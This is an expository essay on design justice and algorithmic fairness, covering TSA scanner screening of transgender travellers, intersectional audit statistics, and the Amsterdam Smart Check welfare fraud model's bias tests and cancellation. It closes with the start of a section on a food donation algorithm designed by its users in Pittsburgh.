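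TSA had already received $18.6 million to finish and install new software (TSA, 2022). By June 2023 about 340 airports were running the software, which needs only one "scan" button. TSA reports that false alarms fell by half. According to the online status report for GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA also checked about 20 airports, where 27 percent of passengers got a pat-down, compared with 52 percent in fiscal year 2022.

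These averages can't show whether trans travellers benefited. If one passenger in 100 were trans and the machines still flagged every one of them, they would account for only one percentage point of the 27. A machine with one button still needs some range of bodies that it lets through. In early tests at two airports, the new software increased groin pat-downs, though TSA told GAO that it had fixed this in later tests. As of October 2023, TSA had not yet done the assessment for discrimination that GAO had recommended.

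The pat-down still allows for only two sexes. According to internal rules quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* (2025), officers judge a passenger's sex by appearance and accept the passenger's correction. If a passenger says they are neither male nor female, officers must tell them that an officer of the same sex has to do the pat-down.

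In February 2025, TSA also barred transgender officers from patting passengers down, to comply with President Trump's executive order recognising only two sexes and defining them as unchangeable. Danielle Mittereder, a transgender woman and TSA officer at Dulles airport near Washington, sued. In her *First Amended Complaint* (2026), she calls the ban sex discrimination. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, says the ban protects female travellers from pat-downs by officers the department regards as male.

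### The matrix of domination

Costanza-Chock expanded the 2018 essay into a book, *Design Justice* (2020). Its central concept is the "matrix of domination", a term the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced in 1990 for systems of power, such as race, class and gender, that interlock in people's lives. In the book's introduction, *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2020), Costanza-Chock stresses Collins's point that everyone gets some mixture of penalty and privilege from these systems. The scanner flagged Costanza-Chock as a risk, but as a white American citizen with a job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Costanza-Chock had no need to fear detention or deportation, as a trans immigrant flagged the same way might.

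Collins looked for domination, and resistance to it, in personal lives, communities and institutions, and Costanza-Chock does the same for design. A sign-up form that offers only two genders denies some people's identity. Facebook's moderation rules, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained, protected white men as a category but not black children. In 2018 the Department of Homeland Security invited bids for software that would vet immigrants by their public social media posts. After protests, it said current technology could not do this and planned instead to spend more than $100 million on 180 people to do the monitoring. Costanza-Chock says that the visa system has always been an algorithm, with or without software, because it follows the priorities of those in power.

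Designers can use the matrix to decide which combinations of disadvantage to check, but somebody has to measure how large any gap is.

### Testing one attribute at a time

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe what happens to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. One of her examples was a lawsuit in which black women accused General Motors of discrimination. The court found no discrimination against women, since the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against black people, since it hired black men. The black women had no claim, although the company had treated them worse than it treated white women or black men.

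A software audit can repeat the court's mistake. Suppose a system wrongly flags 50 of 500 people. The table shows the false positive share for each group, meaning the share of everyone in the group whom it wrongly flags.

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Men | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 320 (11%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

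An auditor who compares women with men finds that the system wrongly flags 10 percent of each group, and comparing black people with white people gives the same result. Yet the system wrongly flags 30 percent of black women, six times the rate for black men or white women. Black women make up a fifth of the women and a fifth of the black people, so the lower rates among the others bring the average for each group down to 10 percent.

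Costanza-Chock therefore wants auditors to routinely test combinations of attributes. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis tools did best on white men and worst on black women. To show this, they had to assemble a new set of test photographs with a range of skin tones.

Auditors who divide people by more and more attributes soon have very few people in each group. If everyone in the table had the same 10 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, a group of 20 would still get six or more wrong flags by chance about once in 90 audits. Six wrong flags are decent evidence of bias if the auditor chose the group in advance, but weak evidence if the auditor searched dozens of groups for the worst result. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the example. Crenshaw described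 a similar problem in court, where judges sometimes allowed black women to use only statistics about black women, who were usually too few for a valid claim. Auditors need some way to decide which combinations to examine more closely and collect more data on, and the people who get flagged may be able to tell them.

### Why equal error rates are not enough

Costanza-Chock would not necessarily call the system just even if every combination of groups had the same error rate, because the same error can harm some people much more than others. Officers told GAO that sequins can also set off the scanner, but an officer can check a sequinned top without raising any question about the traveller's gender.

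Error rates also don't show whether a system should exist. Vetting software could misjudge immigrants of every race and gender equally often and still serve a policy that Costanza-Chock opposes. Costanza-Chock writes that in many cases design justice means refusing to build something rather than making it more inclusive. An auditor can't test that judgement the way they can test error rates, and someone who accepts every figure in an audit may still want the system.

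### Lived experience as design knowledge

Costanza-Chock writes that most cisgender people (those who are not trans) don't know that the scanner assumed two kinds of body, but most trans people do, because it affects them directly. This fits what feminist philosophers call standpoint theory, the idea that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that people at the bottom of a system often notice things about it that others miss. Collins added that every group's view is incomplete.

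In *Design Practices* (2020), a later chapter of the book, Costanza-Chock adds an economic argument based on the work of Eric von Hippel, a management professor at MIT. Explaining an unusual need to a manufacturer takes users time and effort, and the manufacturer has little reason to listen if those users are few or poor. Costanza-Chock argues that explaining is hardest when designers and users lead very different lives. Under pressure from users, the dating app Tinder let people display more genders in 2016, but its search still sorted everyone into men and women.

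Designers often misjudge other people's needs when they try to imagine them. Some have tried out wheelchairs to learn what disability is like, but Costanza-Chock cites a meta-analysis that discredited this exercise. Because these designers lack a regular user's skills, they overestimate what the user has lost, and they tend to think of devices that alter the person's body when the person might prefer a more accessible building. Hiring a more diverse team is worthwhile but doesn't solve the problem, since research suggests that even diverse teams picture a user from the dominant group unless somebody specifies otherwise.

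There is less evidence that including users produces better designs. For the *#MoreThanCode* project, Costanza-Chock and others interviewed 109 people who work on technology for social justice and held focus groups with 79. One funder described a tool for claiming a tax credit that many people used in English but almost nobody used in Spanish or Vietnamese. A programme manager had helped build a text-message system for registering voters, and the team added a voting function that could have revealed how people voted. These stories fit the theory, but the practitioners chose which failures to describe, and nobody ran the same projects with users in charge. Costanza-Chock also knows of no study that compares using invented user profiles with having diverse users on the team.

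### From consultation to control

Costanza-Chock argues that consulting more people isn't enough, because consultation usually begins after a company or agency has defined the problem. Participants can then improve the solution but can't change which problem it addresses. They also supply ideas while the professionals keep most of the money, patents and credit, which Costanza-Chock calls extractive. Costanza-Chock suggests charting a project's place on Arnstein's ladder at each stage of design, and expects very few charts to show community control throughout.

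TSA already consults widely through its Disability and Multicultural Coalition, which has more than 400 member organisations and meets quarterly. Of the seven advocacy groups that GAO interviewed, three said the relevant TSA offices were willing to listen, while four said the agency had made no meaningful changes in response to their long-standing concerns.

At a workshop at the 2015 Allied Media Conference in Detroit, 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organisers drafted principles for an alternative they called design justice. The Design Justice Network, which grew out of the workshop, revised the principles and released them in 2018. More than 300 people and organisations had adopted them by the time the book appeared. Costanza-Chock serves on the network's steering committee and credits the whole community with the main ideas.

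The ten principles put a design's effect on a community ahead of the designer's intentions. They describe the designer as a facilitator and everyone as an expert on their own experience. Under the principles, communities should lead and control the results. Under the last one, designers should look for what already works in a community before they make anything new.

Judging a design by these principles means asking who takes part, who benefits and who is harmed. TSA consulted advocates about its new scanner but made the decisions itself, and passengers in general seem to have had fewer pat-downs. The published averages don't show who is still patted down disproportionately often.

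### Where Costanza-Chock and Benjamin differ

Benjamin and Costanza-Chock mostly agree about what is wrong. Both think that a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, that better software leaves unfair institutions in place, and that people should sometimes refuse a system altogether. Costanza-Chock cites Benjamin's scepticism that design can offer a way out of structural inequality.

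Benjamin and Costanza-Chock disagree partly because they use the word "design" differently. Benjamin's doubts are mainly about designers who make products, whereas Costanza-Chock uses "design" for any planning or problem-solving, which everybody does but only some people are paid to do. The coalition in St Paul that stopped the data-sharing plan was designing in Costanza-Chock's sense.

Their remedies still differ in practice. Costanza-Chock offers a procedure that an agency could use on its next project, with rules about who leads, who owns the result and whom the designers answer to. Benjamin puts more weight on organising, mutual support and other changes that need no new technology. Benjamin's scepticism also applies to the procedure, since an agency could follow it carefully without asking whether the project was needed. The tenth principle is meant to prevent this, but it only works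 if the community can refuse the project.

### Who speaks for a community?

A community can't lead a project unless somebody speaks for it, and people who share a burden often disagree. At the airport, it isn't clear who the community is. Sikh travellers object to alarms caused by turbans, black women object to searches of their hair, and wheelchair users sometimes wait a long time for an officer of the same gender. In the dispute over transgender officers, both sides appeal to the interests of women. Homeland Security says the ban protects female passengers. Mittereder says it adds work for her female colleagues, who are already outnumbered. She also describes a woman in a wheelchair who waited for a pat-down while staff looked for another officer, although Mittereder was present and trained to do it.

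Costanza-Chock accepts that simple ideas of "the community" deserve criticism but still finds the concept worth keeping, and argues that designers should work with organisations that marginalised people lead and can hold to account. In a project on gentrification, for example, designers might interview landlords, developers, officials and wealthier newcomers, but would work under the leadership of groups that represent the residents most directly harmed. This approach is more definite than inviting every interested group to take part. It works well when people agree on who is harmed most, but in a case like Mittereder's, that is part of the dispute.

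A better reply is that somebody speaks for the community under any arrangement. A designer who pictures a typical user is also speaking for other people, and rarely has to show that they agreed to it. In another of Crenshaw's cases, a court refused to let a black woman represent all the women at a helicopter manufacturer because she had specified her race. If only perfect representatives are accepted, people with little power may never get to speak.

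### The best-placed people in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò raises a harder problem in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. He describes a freelance journalist named Helen who offered to hand him her story because she had no idea what it was like to be black. Táíwò is black, but he was also a tenure-track professor, and he suspected the well-meant offer was a trap.

Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory, which he calls "entirely unobjectionable" in the abstract of a 2020 talk for CEPPA, a research centre at the University of St Andrews. He objects to how people often apply it, by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. The people most affected by injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, short of work or without internet access, according to the summary of a later talk, Cooper Union's *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022). They are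 seldom present when people make decisions. Deference can therefore give more power to a group's elite, a problem he calls elite capture.

Attendance at a meeting can mislead a city just as complaints about potholes can. Suppose that everyone in a neighbourhood is black, that 80 percent rent and 20 percent own their homes, and that owners are six times as likely to come to an evening meeting. The owners' share of the room is then

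0.2 × 6 / (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) = 60 percent.

Most of the people at the meeting would gain from rising property prices, which could force the renters out, but the meeting would still count as perfectly representative if it were checked only for race. Anyone who wants software to be tested intersectionally should want the committee that oversees it to be tested the same way.

The objection also applies to the design justice movement, whose principles began with 30 people who were able to attend a conference. Costanza-Chock acknowledges this sort of problem, listing their own advantages at the start of the book and admitting a tension between writing a framework alone and claiming to amplify a movement's knowledge.

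Defenders of design justice can answer that it doesn't require deference to individuals. Costanza-Chock asks for formal accountability, such as a community board that guides and owns a project, and warns that workers may not speak freely with managers in the room. Táíwò acknowledges in his essay for The Philosopher that deference responds to "real, morally weighty experiences" of being ignored or silenced. The two views are compatible if ordinary members can question and replace the people who speak for them. But the principle that everyone is an expert on their own experience can't settle a dispute between an owner and a renter, and a project that relies on it alone has no good answer to Táíwò's criticism.

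### Time and scale

Officials may accept this argument but say they don't have time for community-led design. The TSA screened about 1.6 million passengers a day from 2019 to 2021, and it can't redesign its scanners separately with travellers at every airport. Costanza-Chock concedes that design projects with overlooked communities have stayed small and can't transform an industry by themselves.

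The best counterexample is the disability rights movement, whose activists popularised the slogan "nothing about us without us". Through protests, lawsuits, the Americans with Disabilities Act and pressure on standards bodies, they turned their demands into rules for buildings, broadcasting and the web. The campaigns were slow and Costanza-Chock calls the victories partial, but once a standard for ramps exists, thousands of architects can follow it without campaigning themselves. Leaving people out can also be slow. TSA didn't finish replacing the two-button software that had flagged Costanza-Chock until June 2023, six years after the incident.

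How long such a victory lasts depends on what kind of rule it produces. A 2021 TSA directive assigned transgender officers to pat-downs according to their gender identity, but the agency rescinded it within weeks of the president's order. The Americans with Disabilities Act is a statute, so a president can't repeal it without Congress.

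## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the council that opposed it

In March 2022, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates wrote to the city of Amsterdam, asking it to abandon an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The council was trying to refuse the system altogether, which Costanza-Chock says communities sometimes should do. The city kept developing the model, corrected it for bias, tried it on real applicants, and cancelled it 20 months after the letter.

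### Why the city wanted an algorithm

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home, and the investigation may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who now advises the city on welfare policy. He says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

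In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than its staff did. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

Dutch authorities already had a bad record with such models. In 2013 the national tax authorities adopted one that learned to flag parents who seemed likely to file incorrect childcare benefit claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authorities suspended these parents' benefits and investigated them. Over six years, they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the scandal brought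 down the government in 2021. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted an applicant's education, neighbourhood, gender and children as risk factors.

Another warning came from Rotterdam while Amsterdam was developing Smart Check. From 2018, Rotterdam used a model built by the consulting firm Accenture to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about the top 10 percent. The model's 315 variables included hobbies and caseworkers' impressions of how well a person coped with setbacks. It did not use race or birthplace, but it did use a person's command of Dutch. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors warned that some of its data could bias the results and that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them, according to WIRED. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later tested the model and found that it gave higher risk scores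 to parents, women and young people, among others. Rotterdam's own audit documents indicated that the model was little better than random selection.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials could have foreseen this by reading the list of variables. Age had the most influence on the score, and the list also included the number of children, the mother's age at her first birth, and the time since the city had told someone to learn Dutch. Almost none of the variables described anything a fraudster does. To van Schie and colleagues, the list repeated an old suspicion of migrant mothers in Dutch welfare policy. Reading a list is cheap, and a city can do it before it scores anyone. But Smart Check's much shorter list contained nothing so obviously suspect, and the model still turned out to be biased.

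### Fifteen features and 3,400 old investigations

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as the applicant's total assets, whether they had applied for or received benefits before, and how many addresses the city had on file for them. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

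The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features. This lets staff see, for example, how much a third address raised somebody's score. A high score did not lead to automatic rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also planned to train staff not to trust the score too much.

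The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to apply that label to foreigners' applications, the model could learn to do the same.

The old cases were also unrepresentative, because they included only applications that caseworkers had chosen to investigate. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the manual process flagged only about 7 percent of benefit recipients.

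### The Participation Council's objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups, did not approve it. The council advised the city on work and welfare, whether or not the city had asked.

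City employees presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021, explaining its purpose, its data, their analysis of bias and how it would change the processing of applications. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found Women on Welfare in the late 1970s, said members wanted to know whether the model was to their advantage or disadvantage. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings.

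In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop. The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age and some other variables as signs of fraud. It thought that finding a small percentage of irregularities did not justify invading applicants' privacy so much. It also objected more generally to using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

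The second objection was that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because, by the council's estimate, only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Officials could answer that caseworkers already read every application and that the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, which is a good answer if the model works. But the council was being asked to accept the risk before anyone knew whether the model worked, and an honest applicant stood to gain at most a smaller chance of being investigated.

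The developers took some of the council's advice and reduced the number of variables, removing year of birth among others. That removal was significant because age had been the most influential variable in Rotterdam's model. But they did not stop the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that the members feared another scandal. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, described a more practical worry, that officials could hide behind "digital walls" and make mistakes harder to correct.

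Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. The city council, a separate body from the Participation Council, learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Four ways to measure unfairness

The developers first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

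European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The totals are not perfect, since the city could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results. For the original model, they imply the following numbers per 100 applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 20.9 | 35.4 |
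| Wrongly flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 26.1 | 24.3 |
| Rightly not flagged | 39.3 | 22.6 |

"Rightly" and "wrongly" here depend on the judgement of city staff. The same numbers produce four different measures of fairness:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
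| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that is flagged, suits someone who thinks the city should investigate all groups equally often. The false discovery rate matters if a flag should mean the same thing for everybody. The false positive share measures how much wrongful investigation a group suffers as a whole, and the false positive rate measures the risk that an applicant who has done nothing wrong will be flagged.

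The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures. Its false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Someone defending the model could have quoted that figure alone without saying anything false.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate was too narrowly tied to the efficiency of the model's predictions. This choice is defensible, but it protects groups better than individuals. Only about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, compared with 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent, the same number of mistakes per 100 applicants would have fallen on fewer people in the non-Dutch group. A blameless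 non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a blameless Dutch applicant.

### Why the measures conflict

That example contains most of a proof that the four measures can't all be equal. Write *w* for the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating, *f* for its false positive rate and *s* for its false positive share. Since *f* counts mistakes only among the remaining 1 − *w*,

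*s* = (1 − *w*) × *f*.

In the city's figures, *w* is 47.0 percent for Dutch applicants and 59.7 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Because of this difference, the two groups cannot have both the same *f* and the same *s* unless *f* and *s* are both zero. That would require a model that never flags anyone wrongly, which no real model achieves.

The other three measures can all be equal across the two groups, because the false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. A city could flag 40 percent of each group and be wrong about 35 percent of those it flags, which gives both groups a false positive share of 14 percent. But their false positive rates would still be 26 and 35 percent.

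The difference in *w* may come from staff judgments rather than a real difference between applicants. If staff marked foreigners' files as suspicious more readily, that explains part of the gap between 47.0 and 59.7 percent. The formula still applies to the recorded figures, but a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce the staff's bias.

A better model can narrow the gaps on all four measures at once, although the proof rules out complete equality on all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. A better model might, for example, flag 38 of every 100 Dutch applicants, 12 of them wrongly, and 50 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 14 of them wrongly.

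| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 12.1 |

The imagined model also wrongly flags fewer applicants in both groups and catches more of the applications worth investigating. To build such a model, the city would need more informative data, which it might not be able to collect without intruding further on applicants' lives. If the city only adjusts an existing model, it is much more likely to face a trade-off.

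### Reweighting the old cases

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others.

In an invented example, the training data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them marked as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them marked. A model trained on these data can improve its predictions by using any feature that distinguishes the two groups. To prevent this, the team counts each marked Western case as 1.25 cases and each marked non-Western case as 0.83. It counts each unmarked Western case as 0.83 and each unmarked non-Western case as 1.25. Each group now has a weighted total of 50 marked cases, so distinguishing the groups no longer improves the model's predictions.

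The city reweighted the data in these directions, and the results looked good. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined the team after this, said they could continue "because it was fair."

But reweighting corrects a difference without identifying its cause. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of non-Western applicants, the new weights help to offset that. If these applicants really had made more mistakes, perhaps because they were filling in forms in a second language, the weights cause the model to miss some of them.

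The team also did not try to correct any other bias. The original model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened this gap. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially, so reweighting involved a trade-off.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been advising the city informally for nearly two years. He warned in a letter that equal treatment of migrants overall did not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. Costanza-Chock describes the same problem in arguing for intersectional testing. De Zwart's main objection was that nobody should judge what citizens will do from data on other people's past behaviour. He thought the city had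 used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on a project that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Smart Check put people under suspicion because they resembled others whom the city had investigated, although estimating whether an existing application contains errors is arguably less speculative than predicting a future crime.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

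The direction of the bias reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the city was investigating more people than before, with hardly any improvement in how often it found a problem. The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about false positives, since more investigations with the same success rate would mean more mistakes. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

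A plausible explanation for the increase in investigations is that the model had learned from past cases, more than half of which were worth investigating, while a much smaller share of the new applications were. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 applications deserve investigation, and that the model makes errors at the same rates as the original model did for Dutch applicants. It would rightly flag 31 of the 70 and wrongly flag about 240 of the other 930, so nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. These are not the pilot's figures, but they show why a threshold that looks reasonable on old cases can be far too low for new ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold above 0.56.

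The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the old cases in ways that the weights did not account for. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, the rate of wrongful flags would be 22 percent higher for women than for men. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about one pilot in 12 even if the model treated men and women identically. So the city may have been right to call the analysis inconclusive, but an inconclusive test couldn't show that it had kept its promise to prevent discrimination. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

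He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In early November, De Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it needed the algorithm. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

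### Back to the caseworkers

Cancelling the model meant returning to a manual process that the city had also found to be biased. When the developers tested the original model, they also checked caseworkers' decisions and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners. The original model had the opposite bias, but the pilot showed the same bias as the caseworkers.

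Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this difficult to accept and called the cancellation "a bit like no decision", since many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

They have a point, but the city found that the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The reweighted model looked better than the caseworkers on the old applications, but the pilot didn't compare the two directly. The city had no good evidence that switching would reduce wrongful investigations or spread them more fairly, so it was reasonable to keep the existing process, though the city still needed to address the bias in it.

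The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 draft letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city can't completely prevent bias because every human being has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application. Groot Wassink also planned a trial in which investigators would keep following up suspicious signs but also check some randomly chosen cases.

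Random checks would show how often each group's files contain errors, including files that nobody had found suspicious. Neither reweighting nor a second reader can provide this information. The city could then tell whether caseworkers were looking in the wrong places. But it would have to investigate some people without any reason to suspect them, as it did when it visited every applicant at home.

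Unequal treatment by staff is still an issue in the Netherlands. In July 2026 the magazine *Binnenlands Bestuur* reported that people who apply for welfare are treated unequally. Answering questions about the article, the Dutch government said that the law lets municipalities consider what each person needs, that people entitled to welfare should be able to count on a certain level of support, and that local councils should ensure this. Caseworkers can use their discretion to make allowances for someone's circumstances, but this also means that two caseworkers may treat the same application differently.

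### Advice without a veto

The Participation Council was at the placation level of Arnstein's ladder because officials kept the final decision. Its advice changed the model's inputs, so it had more influence than the critics of the TSA's body scanners. Its members cared most about whether the model should be built at all, but the council had no power over that decision.

openresearch.amsterdam concludes that participation played a "crucial role" in developing the algorithm, and that the final decision reflected the same concerns the council had raised. The two sets of concerns did overlap. But Groot Wassink stopped the project because of the pilot's results, and nothing suggests that he would have done so if the bias test had gone well. The council's objections to privacy and proportionality would have applied even to an unbiased model, and the city never accepted them as a reason to stop.

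If the Participation Council had had a veto in March 2022, the city would have saved some of the money and spared the pilot's applicants a model that may have been unfair to them. The city might also have lost useful test results, including the measurements of caseworkers' bias, because the first results came after the council's letter. A veto over live use alone would still have let the city test the model on old applications, with no consequences for anyone.

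The result doesn't prove the council was right to refuse. The council could not have known that the bias would reverse, and a pilot with a higher threshold might have gone better. Van der Vliet said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for opposing the pilot. When reporters asked her about discrimination by caseworkers, she answered that the council had always said it existed. So she was not defending the old process, although refusing the model would have left it in place.

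Some opponents would reject any such system. Amnesty International (2023) says that experience shows it is almost impossible to develop algorithms free of bias or discrimination. That is probably true, but it isn't enough to justify refusal, because caseworkers aren't free of bias either. The argument for refusal is stronger when it rests on how much harm an error does, who suffers it, and what else the city could do with the money. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address constant demands for paperwork and benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Its mistakes would mostly lead to unnecessary offers of help, though it would still have to search through personal data.

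In 2024 the city discontinued the Participation Council. Bodaar said the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants, and that perhaps it had been unfortunate to start with one of the most complicated systems.

### What claimants think, and what others think they think

De Koning attributed the council's opposition partly to emotion. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025) suggests another possibility, that officials and the public misjudge what claimants want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides on benefits faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more people.

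In the first survey, 987 Americans considered 36 combinations of speed and error. The AI might cut the usual eight-week wait by one to six weeks and make 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. In all 36 combinations, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by an average of 5.9 points.

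Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. In a second survey, of 1,462 people in Britain, participants earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew claimants, had once claimed other benefits, or expected to claim in future. A well-meaning official who tries to imagine a claimant's view may therefore get it wrong, much as designers do when they try out wheelchairs.

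Claimants don't seem to worry more about errors than other people do. In a third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about the same weight to accuracy as non-claimants did, but only about half as much weight to speed. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Telling people in the British survey that they could appeal to a human official had no significant effect on their preferences. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, participants on average slightly preferred the public servant. The more they disliked an AI, the more they expected their trust in the government to fall if the government used it.

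The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), which announced the results, begins with Smart Check and calls for development processes that include vulnerable groups. The study supports asking claimants directly, but it doesn't show that a body like the Participation Council would represent them accurately. Van der Vliet said everyone on the council was against Smart Check, whereas claimants and non-claimants in the surveys differed by only about six points out of 100. The surveys were about faster decisions in other countries rather than fraud investigations, so Dutch recipients might have been more hostile to Smart Check than these figures suggest. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. The city could have shown a random sample of them the council's objections and the developers' answers to find out how many agreed with the 15 people who advised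 it.

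## A food donation algorithm designed by its users in Pittsburgh

A project in Pittsburgh gave participants a more direct role than Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could only advise on a model that officials were already developing. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each built a small model of their own views on who should get donated food. Software then combined the models to rank the possible recipients of each donation.

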